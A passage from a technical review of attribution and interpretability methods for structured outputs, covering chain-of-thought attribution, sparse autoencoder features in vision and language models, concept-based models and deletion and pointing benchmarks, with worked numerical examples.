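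$$\log p(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau)$$

The indicator $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The weights $\alpha$ apply to the prompt's units $x_s$, the weights $\beta$ apply to earlier generated units, and $\log p$ is averaged over the unit's tokens. One run with a unit missing shows its effect on every later unit, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of units.

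AttriCoT's default version removes one unit per run. Without a penalty on large weights, its equations then fit the data exactly, and each weight equals the fall in log-probability when its unit is missing. The result is a complete table of leave-one-out effects, which can understate a unit's importance when other units repeat its information. A version that also removes pairs of units scored less than 1% higher on a set of school maths problems. The weights measure direct effects, and an analyst can't chain the equations to get total effects, because each equation predicts a probability but takes as input only whether each unit is present.

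Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured something closer to a total effect. For each sentence in a reasoning trace, they had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, which let the model write a different sentence in its place. From the second set, they kept the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning, then measured how far the distribution of final answers differed between the two sets. An average trace had 144 sentences and so requires roughly 14,400 continuations, while AttriCoT needs about one run per sentence.

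In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the first digit, 6, needs only three binary digits. The share of continuations with the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13, the model started to convert the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the model had not done the conversion yet.

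The two methods can rank the same sentences differently. Suppose the trace later says "floor(log₂(419,430)) + 1 = 19". Removing this line probably makes "The answer is 19 bits" much less likely, so the line would rank high in AttriCoT. If the model has to replace the line with a different sentence, it will probably do the same calculation a little later and still answer 19, so the line would rank low in Bogdan and colleagues' method. Sentence 13 may show the opposite pattern. The model might never have done the calculation if that sentence hadn't proposed it, but the conclusion can follow from the completed calculation alone. In Bogdan and colleagues' 20 traces, planning and backtracking sentences affected the final answer more than calculations did.

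Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects by stopping later tokens from attending to a sentence. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.20 with the sentence-to-sentence effects from the new continuations, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. They consider these correlations substantial because random variation in the continuations lowers them, but they are too low for one measure to replace the other.

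Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with this attention-based approach, adapted to remove sentences, on four models and five datasets. AttriCoT did better in 19 of 20 cases, though often by small margins on logic puzzles. Their test measured the fall in log-probability of the original sentence, which is also what AttriCoT measures. The attention-based approach measures changes in the whole token distribution, so the test suited it less well. AttriCoT is better for explaining why a particular sentence appeared. An analyst needs to generate new continuations to find where the reasoning could have gone another way.

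### Images and text in one graph

Models that reason about images add another difficulty, because an image patch may affect the answer only through words the model wrote about it. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, which builds a graph like CAGE's over image patches, prompt tokens and generated tokens. In one example, an officer's cap was important evidence, and the reasoning mentioned "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 patches. Following only the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it 2nd.

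The weights $W$ come from attention, with negative values again set to zero. Unlike CAGE, VTRACE divides the whole table by its largest entry and multiplies a path of $n$ steps by $\gamma^n$:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

The rows of this table don't have to add up to 1, so a token with only weak links to earlier ones passes little credit back. VTRACE then rescales the image's total credit relative to the text's by masking the image, the text and both. If these masks lower the log-probability of the response by 6, 4 and 12 respectively, the Shapley values are $\tfrac{1}{2}(6 + 12 - 4) = 7$ for the image and 5 for the text. Without this rescaling, text tended to displace image patches from the top ranks.

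Across six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, the average deletion score was 0.187 with all paths and 0.273 with direct links only. Leaving out the correction between image and text raised it only to 0.200, so the paths mattered more. The test re-scored the complete response with its words fixed, so the gain from using paths can't come from words that would have changed. It more likely comes from the fact that each weight describes how tokens exchange information within single layers. Information from the cap can pass into the internal vector at "badge" and from there to later tokens, even if the word "badge" stays the same. VTRACE needs paths to follow this information, whereas removing the cap and running the whole model captures its effect in one step.

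### Text without a left-to-right order

A diffusion language model revises the whole text over many steps. A token can depend on tokens to its right, so CAGE's table would contain loops. An analyst could remove them by giving each position a separate row at every step, because each step can influence only later steps. A text of 100 tokens generated in 64 steps would need 6,400 rows.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) presents DLIG, a method that shows when the prompt supports the output, though it doesn't build such a graph. At each step, DLIG holds fixed the tokens the model has filled in so far and applies Integrated Gradients between a masked prompt and the real one, at a chosen layer of the network. The target score is the log-probability of the filled-in tokens, or their average log-probability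 when their number grows from step to step. This gives one attribution per prompt token, layer and step.

DLIG was tested on DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model. When the model had to fill in the third sentence of a five-sentence story, it drew on the text on both sides of the gap, but more on the text before it. In the first steps, the model's reliance on the surrounding text was unrelated to the quality of the final sentence, but the link grew stronger in later steps. The model did poorly at this task, with a word-overlap score of about 12%, so the pattern may not hold for better models.

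In a second task, the model had to follow a chain of facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus" to choose between two answers. Attribution concentrated on the correct chain almost equally whether the model answered correctly or not. This is evidence against the idea that wrong answers came from reading the wrong facts.

DLIG holds the filled-in tokens fixed at every step, so it measures the direct effect at each step. If a prompt word determines a token at step 5, and that token shapes the rest of the sentence, the later maps will attribute to the prompt word only the support it still adds. To measure the total effect, an analyst would have to change the prompt at step 5 and rerun the remaining steps. Aswal and Hudelot recommend DLIG as a first check before such experiments because it takes little compute.

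### Links between boxes and between pixels

Vision models usually predict all pixels or boxes in one pass, so most have no equivalent of a prefix, but detectors still link their outputs. Suppose two boxes overlap heavily, with confidences of 0.8 for box A and 0.7 for box B. If a reflective jacket raises B's confidence to 0.9, non-maximum suppression deletes A instead of B. The gradient of A's score shows no influence from the jacket, even though the jacket is why A is missing from the final list. In detection transformers, the queries for different boxes exchange information through attention, so evidence for one object can lower the score of another. A heatmap made only from one query's attention to the image omits this exchange.

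Seyyedsalehi, Soleymani and Rabiee (2022), in *SOInter*, developed an explanation method for models with such links. Their main examples are energy-based models, which give every possible combination of outputs a number, the energy, and return the combination with the lowest. One of their test functions has four inputs and two outputs, each 0 or 1:

$$E = (x_1 y_1 + x_4)(1 - y_2) + (x_2(1 - y_1) + x_3)\,y_2$$

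Let $x_1 = x_2 = -1$, $x_3 = 0$ and $x_4 = 0.5$. The lowest energy is −1, at $y_1 = 0$ and $y_2 = 1$. If $x_3$ rises to 1, the lowest energy is −0.5, at $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$. The total effect of the change in $x_3$ is to flip $y_1$, but this effect passes entirely through $y_2$. With $y_2$ held at 1, $x_3$ adds the same amount of energy for both values of $y_1$, so its direct effect on $y_1$ is zero.

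SOInter trains one network to select the inputs that matter for a target output, and a second to estimate the energy of any combination of inputs and outputs. It hides the unselected inputs, runs the model, and replaces the target's new value with its original one. If the energy rises, the original value no longer fits with the other outputs, and SOInter penalizes the selecting network.

On artificial data with four known relevant inputs, SOInter identified those inputs more reliably overall than LIME and a sampling method for Shapley values. On small pictures of horses, the pixels it selected for one output pixel lay close to that pixel. A method that ignored links between outputs might well have selected the same pixels, so this result is weak evidence about whether modelling the links helped.

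Seyyedsalehi and colleagues' claim that the older methods ignore the other outputs is true of how those methods fit their explanations, but LIME reruns the whole model each time it hides part of the input. If hiding $x_3$ flips $y_2$ and thereby $y_1$, LIME records the change in $y_1$. Masking a vision model's input and reading its final output therefore measures a total effect, whereas re-scoring a fixed text does not. For a detector, an analyst can compare the gradient of one raw box's score with the effect of masking on the final list of boxes. If hiding the jacket brings box A back but leaves A's raw score unchanged, the jacket acted through the other box.

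## Concepts behind regions and tokens

A concept can be present in an image and active in a model without being used for a particular output. For example, a vision model might locate a horse in a photograph of a horse and rider. The rider is visible in the image, and the concept "rider" is active in the model if an internal feature that responds to riders has a high value, which people can check by reading that value. But the model may not have used the concept to find the horse, since the horse's score might stay the same if someone switched the feature off. Showing that the model used it requires an attribution or, better, an experiment that changes the feature.

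Dreyer and colleagues use this photograph to introduce L-CRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from pixels to concepts. They point out that the most active features in such a scene may belong to the rider, or to no object at all. One feature that did contribute to the horse's score responded to vertical bars, and it lay on the hurdle. These invented numbers show how activity and use can differ:

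| Channel responds to | Activation | Relevance for the horse | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | 6 | 5 | Horse |
| Vertical bars | 3 | 3 | Hurdle |
| Riding helmets | 9 | 0 | Rider |

All three concepts are present and active. The helmet channel is the most active, but the model used only the other two for the horse.

### How L-CRP finds and locates a concept

L-CRP first assigns relevance to the outputs being explained. To explain "horse" in a segmentation model, it assigns a relevance of 1 to the "horse" output of every pixel labelled "horse" and 0 to all other outputs. The analyst can also choose a smaller region, such as the wheels of a bus. For a detector, L-CRP starts from the class logit of one box, so it explains the label but not the coordinates.

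Under LRP's basic rule, starting every pixel with a relevance of 1 gives each pixel equal weight, regardless of its logit. LRP divides relevance in fixed proportions, so a pixel with a logit of 8 and one with a logit of 1 both pass back a total of 1. If the method started from the logits instead, the first pixel would count eight times as much as the second.

The relevance then moves back through the network until it reaches the layer whose channels the analyst wants to examine. A channel's relevance is the sum over all its positions. To locate channel $c$ in the image, L-CRP keeps that channel's relevance, sets the relevance of all other channels in the layer to zero, and continues back to the pixels:

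$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}} \, \delta_{jc} \, R_j$$

$\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, continuing from the vertical-bar channel alone gives a heatmap that adds up to 3 and lies on the hurdle. Because every step uses fixed proportions, the heatmaps of all of a layer's channels add up to the ordinary heatmap if no relevance bypasses the layer through a skip connection.

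People still have to name the channels. L-CRP helps by collecting the images in which a channel was most relevant and cropping them to the relevant part. But the name can depend on the class. In the detector YOLOv6, one channel for wavy texture contributed to detecting beds through their blankets, birds through their feathers and boats through the surrounding water.

Concepts can add information when a heatmap only repeats the mask. When DeepLabV3+ segmented a bus, the heatmap covered the whole bus, but the two most relevant channels in one layer responded to wheels and to the yellow and black of a school bus.

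### Removing and inserting concepts

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether these relevance scores reflect how much the model uses each channel. They set channels to zero, starting with the most relevant, and measured how much the prediction's logits changed. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with every channel in a layer at zero and restoring the most relevant ones first. They ran both tests on 100 predictions in about 20 layers of each model. In this table, the first number is for removal and the second is for insertion. Higher is better, but only values in the same column are comparable.

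| Channels ranked by | U-Net, Cityscapes | DeepLabV3+, Pascal VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | YOLOv6, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 4.32 / 5.18 | 3.24 / 3.27 | 2.39 / 2.78 | 1.45 / 1.37 |
| LRP-γ | 4.90 / 5.54 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.02 / 2.60 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
| Gradient | 4.81 / 5.65 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.38 | 1.09 / 1.19 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 / 3.63 | 2.11 / 2.36 | 1.43 / 2.09 | 1.00 / 1.35 |

LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, and LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. Both outperformed mean activation in every column, which is good evidence that a strongly active concept is often not the one the model used. The choice among relevance methods mattered less, and a plain gradient was best on DeepLabV3+.

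Even with the rankings, there are still many concepts to inspect. With LRP-γ, covering 80% of the relevance took between 18% and 42% of the channels, depending on the model. In a layer with 512 channels, even 18% is about 90 concepts.

### Concepts that encode the surroundings

Since L-CRP locates each concept, it can also measure how much of a concept's evidence comes from outside the object. The context score of concept $i$ is the share of its positive relevance $a^+$ that falls outside the object, averaged over $n$ images:

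$$C_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{p \,\notin\, \text{object}} a^+_{ip}(x_m)}{\sum_{p} a^+_{ip}(x_m)}$$

If 2.7 of the 3 units of relevance for vertical bars fall on the hurdle, the score for that image is 0.9. Using the channel's activation map instead of its relevance can inflate the score. In a picture of several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin was active on all of them, so most of its activation lay outside the box of the giraffe in question.

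Dreyer and colleagues checked the context scores by covering the background with noise or plain colours and measuring how much each concept's relevance changed. Across the four models, the correlation between score and measured change was between 0.55 and 0.80, with a typical error of 0.17. With activation maps, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.71, with a typical error of 0.40. Activation maps therefore ranked the concepts almost as well but greatly overestimated how much the concepts encoded the background.

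In this check, the context score and the measured change both come from relevance values, so their agreement doesn't show that the model's output depends on the background. Dreyer and colleagues tested that directly in two experiments, after noticing that YOLOv6 used dog concepts to detect frisbees. First they painted the dog out of a photograph, and the detector missed the frisbee. Then they left the images unchanged and set the dog channels to zero. The frisbee logit fell by about 6% on average when a dog was in the picture and did not change significantly otherwise. A drop that small is still enough to lose a detection that was already close to the threshold.

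Removing "person" concepts also affected surfboard detections more than removing "surfboard" concepts affected person detections. In the training images, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, while only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard, so the absence of a person is much stronger evidence against a surfboard than the reverse.

### Sparse features in segmentation models

The channel for blankets, feathers and water shows that one channel can respond to several things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activation vector $h$ as a much longer vector $z$, in which most values are zero, and then to rebuild $h$ from it:

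$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the activations. An analyst can therefore change one feature, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the model. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while limiting how many features are active at once.

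Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, and a linear layer trained to label each image patch. In one photograph, they suppressed a feature that seemed to respond to sand. They also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the sand feature differed from the original run. The linear layer then labelled the sand patches "earth, ground" or "water", and the other labels hardly changed. This is direct evidence that the model uses the feature, but the paper gives only examples and does not count how often such edits work.

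In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained models to segment brain tumours and rescaled the most active sparse features in the 60 worst-segmented scans of each patient group. The average Dice score rose from 25.3% to 43.0% for adults, from 58.8% to 62.0% for children and from 59.2% to 63.8% for patients in sub-Saharan Africa. When they applied the adult model to children's scans, it labelled too much tissue as oedema (swelling). Suppressing the oedema features raised the Dice score for that class from 39.4% to 74.2%, compared with 60.0% for a standard filter that removes isolated fragments. In a separate comparison, changing random features had little effect.

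These experiments show that the features affect the masks. However, Ahmed and colleagues tried a range of strengths and measured the results against correct segmentations, which a hospital would not have for a new scan. They suggest choosing the strength based on signals such as the model's uncertainty, but the reported gains don't show how well that would work.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that tumour-related features made up 28.8% of total activation in a transformer called SegFormer but 2.8% in a U-Net. They conclude from activation alone that the U-Net relies almost exclusively on background features. But a large share of activation isn't evidence of reliance, as the helmet channel in the horse example shows. The background also fills most of a brain scan, so its features have more places to be active.

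Activity can still help predict errors. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of MedSAM, a medical segmentation model. In failed segmentations, fewer features were active, their values were lower, and features for tumours were often weak. A classifier trained on these features from one set of prostate scans scored 73.6% at ranking failures in another set. Guessing scores 50%, and methods based on the model's confidence scored between 48% and 53%.

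However, a weak tumour feature may mean either that the model overlooked a tumour or that it drew a mask where there was no tumour. Both occur among the failures, so the feature's value alone can't distinguish them. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that their method records which concepts occur but doesn't show how they cause a prediction.

Both medical studies locate a feature by the patches where it is active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show that this can mislead, because attention moves information between patches and a feature can be active far from the patches it depends on. In CLIP, another vision transformer, a feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor but depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image. Their method, CaFE, uses the feature's activation as the target score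 and attributes it to image patches. Inserting the patches that CaFE ranked highest restored the feature's activation more effectively than inserting the patches where it was most active.

They inspected 100 features in each layer by hand and found this kind of mismatch in about 14% of those in layer 22, but rarely before layer 9. CaFE and L-CRP both trace a concept back to the image. CaFE starts from a feature and shows why it is active, even if the model never uses that feature. Because L-CRP starts from the prediction, its map shows only evidence that contributed to that prediction.

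*SegCompass* (2026) builds sparse features into the segmentation model itself. Its autoencoder encodes the image, the user's request and the model's written reasoning, and the mask decoder works from a heatmap derived from the selected features. By design, the model uses these features to produce the mask, but people still have to check whether the features are named correctly.

### Reading sparse features in text

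A language model has an activation vector at every token, so an analyst runs the sparse autoencoder once per token. If 128 features are active at each one, a 200-token response produces 25,600 non-zero values. To compare responses, the analyst has to pool each feature's values into one number. The result depends heavily on the pooling rule, as this invented example for a single feature shows:

| Activation over 200 tokens | Maximum | Mean | Highest mean over 10 tokens in a row |
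|---|---|---|---|
| 9 at one token, 0 elsewhere | 9 | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| 5 at ten tokens in a row, 0 elsewhere | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 at every token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each rule ranks a different response first. Taking the maximum catches a single decisive word but is also sensitive to a single stray one. In the retrieval experiments of *Latent Terms* (2026), it did slightly worse than a sum, probably because it discards repeated weaker activations. It can also fail to distinguish between texts. When *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared pooling rules on Gemma-3-27B, scores based on the maximum were all close to 1.

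The mean captures a theme that runs through the response but almost erases a short passage. Taking the highest mean over a window, one of the rules in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), works well when the evidence is about as long as the window. Another approach, used in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), is to keep only the strongest few features at each token and then sum across tokens. This can remove the feature in the last row completely, because it may not be among the strongest at any token.

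A further option is to learn the weights. With $h_t$ as the activation vector at token $t$, an attention probe learns one direction $\theta_q$ for choosing tokens and another, $\theta_v$, for scoring them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(\theta_v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\theta_q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_q \cdot h_k}}$$

This should combine the advantages of the other rules, but the probe has to learn from examples which tokens matter. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that this approach consistently performed worse than taking the mean, especially on long responses. If the evidence is rare in the training data, training gives the probe little information about which tokens contain it. Those experiments used a different kind of feature vector, but the problem applies to any learned weights and is serious for an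 auditor looking for rare behaviour.

Many classifiers avoid pooling by reading only the last token, whose vector can include information from the whole text. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that reading the last token detected truthfulness and sentiment better than max pooling in all three models they tested. But those labels describe a complete answer or review, and the last token of a long response may contain little information about one false sentence near the beginning.

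Pooling also can't correct a feature that responds to wording instead of meaning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, describe a feature that is active on "wait" when a model reconsiders its reasoning, but also in "Please wait by the entrance". A model can also reconsider without using the word. They therefore trained autoencoders on the average activation of passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of features, 34.8% represented a higher-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level autoencoder. After they removed the usual cue words, the new features still detected 66% of passages in which the model reconsidered, while two token-level versions detected less than 5%.

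The method averages across tokens before encoding, and the order matters because the encoder sets negative values to zero. If a feature's value before this step is 3 at one token and −3 at another, encoding first gives 3 and 0, with a mean of 1.5, while averaging first gives 0. Averaging first therefore suppresses a cue that the rest of the passage contradicts, but it also loses the position of the evidence.

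All these scores measure activity, sometimes in a different model from the one that wrote the text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass documents through a separate "reader" model and take the maximum value of each feature. This works for text from any source, including models whose internals are secret. The scores show which concepts are present in a text, as the reader model represents them, but provide no evidence about which concepts the original model used to write it.

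Even in the right model, a direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for changing the output. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The range ran from the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept, $\Delta\mu$, to a detector that also corrects for how much activations vary within each group, roughly $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma$ describes that variation. Suppose two activation values both rise by 1 when a text is true, but their variances are 1 and 9. The detector weights them 1 and 1/9 because the second is less reliable. If later layers depend mainly on the second value, adding the detector's direction to the activations will hardly affect the output.

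When the directions were compared at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept the best directions for changing the output were at least as close to the mean difference as the best ones for detection were. So if an auditor finds a concept with a probe but sees no effect when adding the probe's direction, they can't conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

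### From one token's logit to a span

An attribution graph goes beyond pooled scores by tracing how features led to an output. Its nodes are input tokens, features active at particular tokens and layers, and the logit of one output token. An edge measures how much one node directly contributed to another. Suppose feature $s$ has activation $z_s$ and direction $d_s$, and a later feature $r$ responds to direction $e_r$. If attention weights and other nonlinear steps keep their values from the original run, the network between the two features acts as a linear map $J$, and the edge is

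$$A_{s \to r} = z_s \; e_r \cdot (J d_s)$$

For the last edge, the output weights of the target token replace $e_r$. In the refund example, a graph for the word "no" in the refusal might show that a feature for "40 days" activated a feature for "deadline passed", which added 2 to the logit. A feature for refusals might add 0.5. The part of the activations that the sparse features fail to reconstruct might add another 0.8, and it appears in the graph as an unnamed error node. Then 0.8 of the 3.3 in positive support, or 24%, would have no explanation.

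Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to the order date. A necessary check is therefore to change the feature and run the unmodified model, in which attention can change too.

An analyst can cover the whole refusal by using the span's log-probability as the target. The graph is a linear approximation, so contributions to several tokens add up and one graph can cover the whole span. But if the analyst merges a feature's nodes at different tokens, opposing effects can cancel.

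A graph for the refusal treats the generated "40" as an input, so it has no edge back to the features that led the model to generate it. The analyst has to build a separate graph for "40" and join the two, much as CAGE joins influences between tokens. The joining step needs its own test because a token is either picked or not. A feature that added 0.1 to the logit of "40" may have determined the choice if the logit of "39" was almost as high, or made no difference if it was much lower.

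### Models built from named concepts

Instead of searching for concepts after training, developers can build them into the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. Just before the layer that produces logits, the model expresses its activation vector as a sum of concept vectors. In general form, if known concept $k$ has activation $c_k$ and vector $v_k$, the logit of token $y$ is

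$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k \,(v_k \cdot W_y) + u \cdot W_y + r \cdot W_y$$

Here $W_y$ holds the output weights for the token, $u$ is the part assigned to concepts without names, and $r$ is the remainder. If the concept "refund policy" has an activation of 2 and the product of its vector with $W_y$ is 1.5, the concept adds 3 to the logit. The developers can also strengthen or suppress a concept by changing $c_k$.

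Contributions to logits, and to differences between logits, add up exactly across a span. Dividing a log-probability among concepts requires another rule, because the softmax is not linear.

The concept names come from an annotation system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text in chunks. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller training runs, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale. By the team's own measures, larger models predicted concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through those concepts.

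They argue that sparse autoencoders have a basic weakness, because a feature can help reconstruct an activation without being a unit the model computes with. Concepts built into the model avoid part of this problem, since changing $c_k$ changes the logit. But an exact sum describes only the last step, as the last-layer heatmap did for the polyp network. The formula shows that "refund policy" added 3, but not what made that concept active.

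A concept's name can also be wrong even if its contribution is exact. The training labels apply to chunks of text, so a concept called "refund policy" could respond to complaints that often appear in the same chunks. An auditor can test this with complaints that don't mention refunds and with refund policies in unusual wording. A large contribution from $u$ or $r$ can't be tested this way, because that part of the prediction has no name.

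## Testing explanations of structured outputs

Researchers usually check an attribution with a deletion or insertion test. With a classifier, they nearly always measure the score that the attribution explained. A structured output has many other scores, and a researcher who measures one of those can reject a correct explanation.

Nguyen proposes a rule that prevents this. A test should change only the eligible inputs, keep whatever is held fixed at its actual value, and measure the same target score that the attribution explained. In the earlier French translation, for example, removing "black" from the prompt affects "noir" the most, so an explanation of "noir" that ranks "black" first is correct. But removing "dog" affects the whole sentence the most, so a researcher who tests the explanation on the sentence's log-probability will prefer a ranking with "dog" first and reject the correct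 one.

Changing the wrong inputs causes a similar error. If a test can remove any token, an explanation that attributes "noir" mostly to the prefix "Le chien est" may score higher than one that covers only the prompt. The higher score would come from ranking the prefix tokens, so it wouldn't show which explanation ranks the prompt tokens better.

For a span, the rule means re-scoring the original text, as the deletion tests of CAGE did.

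### A benchmark for segmentation maps

Sakib and colleagues built a benchmark that tests segmentation maps by intervention instead of by eye. Its score is the mean probability of the chosen class $c$ over the request region $M$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} p^c_{ij}(x)$$

The benchmark deletes the highest-ranked pixels inside the region and, separately, the highest-ranked pixels outside it. With $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ as these two sets of pixels, the drops are

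$$D_{\text{in}} = s(x) - s(x \setminus T_{\text{in}}), \qquad D_{\text{out}} = s(x) - s(x \setminus T_{\text{out}})$$

A large drop inside the region counts in a map's favour, while a large drop outside counts against it as leakage. The benchmark also computes the ratio of the two drops. Further tests measure how much the score recovers as pixels are restored in order of importance, how stable the map is under small changes to the image, and how long it takes to compute.

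Sakib and colleagues ran three pretrained models (DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP) on two collections of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC and SBD. They compared four explanation methods: pooled gradients, element-wise gradients, direct intervention, and their own method, Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA). Direct intervention hides regions of the image and records the effect. DEA combines gradients with direct intervention, strengthening the attribution map where the two agree and keeping the intervention result where the gradients are unstable.

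Direct intervention did best in the deletion test, while element-wise gradients were the fastest and most stable. DEA beat element-wise gradients on deletion in all 11 runs on SBD and all 6 on Pascal VOC, but took longer because it has to rerun the model. The insertion test produced a very different order:

| Method | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gradients | 0.281 | 0.123 |
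| Element-wise gradients | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| DEA | 0.114 | 0.074 |
| Direct intervention | 0.097 | 0.031 |

The best method for deletion came last for insertion on both datasets. Sakib and colleagues observe that broad maps do better on insertion even when they are less selective. This is probably because a few pixels from every part of an object let a model recognise it sooner than many pixels from one part. The gains on SBD varied between runs, with standard deviations of nearly 0.2 for both gradient methods, so the difference between those two may not be meaningful.

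Direct intervention does well on the deletion benchmark partly because it makes its map in much the same way as the benchmark tests it, by removing parts of the image and measuring the drop. DEA has some of the same advantage over element-wise gradients. This doesn't matter to a user who wants to know what would happen if part of the image were missing, since measuring the effect is the right way to find out. But it makes the result weaker evidence that gradient maps are worse for other purposes.

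### When leakage is real

The leakage measure has a more basic problem. Suppose a model labels a cyclist as "rider" and relies partly on the bicycle, which lies outside the request region. Two maps agree about the pixels inside the region but disagree about the surroundings:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked pixels outside the rider | Bicycle | Sky |
| Drop after deleting the top pixels inside | 0.60 | 0.60 |
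| Drop after deleting the top pixels outside | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Map A is the better explanation because it highlights the part of the surroundings that the model uses, but by this measure it has a lot of leakage. Map B scores better, with almost no leakage, by highlighting pixels that don't matter.

The same ambiguity affects the benchmark's results. For element-wise gradients on Pascal VOC, the reported outside drop was about 2.57 with DeepLabV3, 0.27 with FCN and 0.12 with LRASPP. Sakib and colleagues attribute the high value to the way the maps for this model are concentrated. DeepLabV3 may instead rely more on the surroundings, and the measure can't separate the two explanations. A mean probability also can't change by more than 1, so the 2.57 must have been rescaled somehow.

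They also list failure cases in which DEA highlighted textured areas near the object after intervention had repeatedly identified those areas as relevant. If hiding such an area lowers the object's score, the map correctly includes it.

Heat outside the region is a fault only when the model doesn't depend on those pixels. A fairer measure of leakage would be the share of a map's heat that falls outside the region, on areas that can be removed without changing the score. In the example, this measure would count the heat on the sky but not the heat on the bicycle.

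### Pointing tests

Many papers test a map by comparing it with a human outline of the object. In the pointing game, a map passes if its brightest pixel lies inside the outline. Other tests measure how much the whole map overlaps the outline. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its maps of image classifiers did about 28% better on overlap measures than the next-best method's. This is good evidence that the maps locate objects, but if a classifier recognises boats by the water, a correct map would highlight the water and score poorly on these tests.

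*Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) combines the pointing game with measures of coverage and spill, which penalise a map for missing part of the object and for extending beyond it. It notes that explanations often highlight only parts of an object, while the outline covers all of it. This need not be a defect, since MiSuRe recovered most of a segmentation from about a fifth of the object's area, and a map that highlights only that fifth may be more informative than one that fills the outline. In contrast, the last-layer heatmap of the polyp network would do well on all these tests whenever the segmentation was good, because it is a copy of the model's logits.

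A pointing test is sound when researchers know which pixels the model uses. Hoyer and colleagues ensured this by placing textures behind their digits. With natural images, researchers can first edit the outlined area and keep only the images where the edit changes the prediction. This confirms that the area matters, though the model may use other areas too.

Pramanik and colleagues use a text version of the pointing test. They join a passage from a story to a science passage that answers a question, then subtract the attribution on the story from the attribution on the labelled evidence in the science passage. One of their questions is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. A language model can very probably answer this without using the science passage, and if it does, strong attribution to that passage would be wrong.

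Their results also suggest that pointing and removal tests can rank methods differently. On GPT-J, Integrated Gradients beat fAML, a method that learns which tokens to mask, in every removal test, but did worse on the pointing test. This is weak evidence, because the two kinds of test used different datasets and the pointing scores are the implausibly high ones mentioned earlier.

### Removing passages from text

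Tests of text attribution often remove the $k$ highest-ranked passages and re-score the original response. If $C$ is the complete source text, $C_{-k}$ is the text without those passages and $y$ is the response, the drop is

$$\text{Drop}_k = \log p(y \mid C) - \log p(y \mid C_{-k})$$

This shows whether the top passages matter, but not whether the sizes of the attributions are right. To check the sizes, researchers remove many random sets of passages. For each set, they add up the attributions of the remaining passages to predict the log-probability of the response, then measure the actual log-probability. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values.

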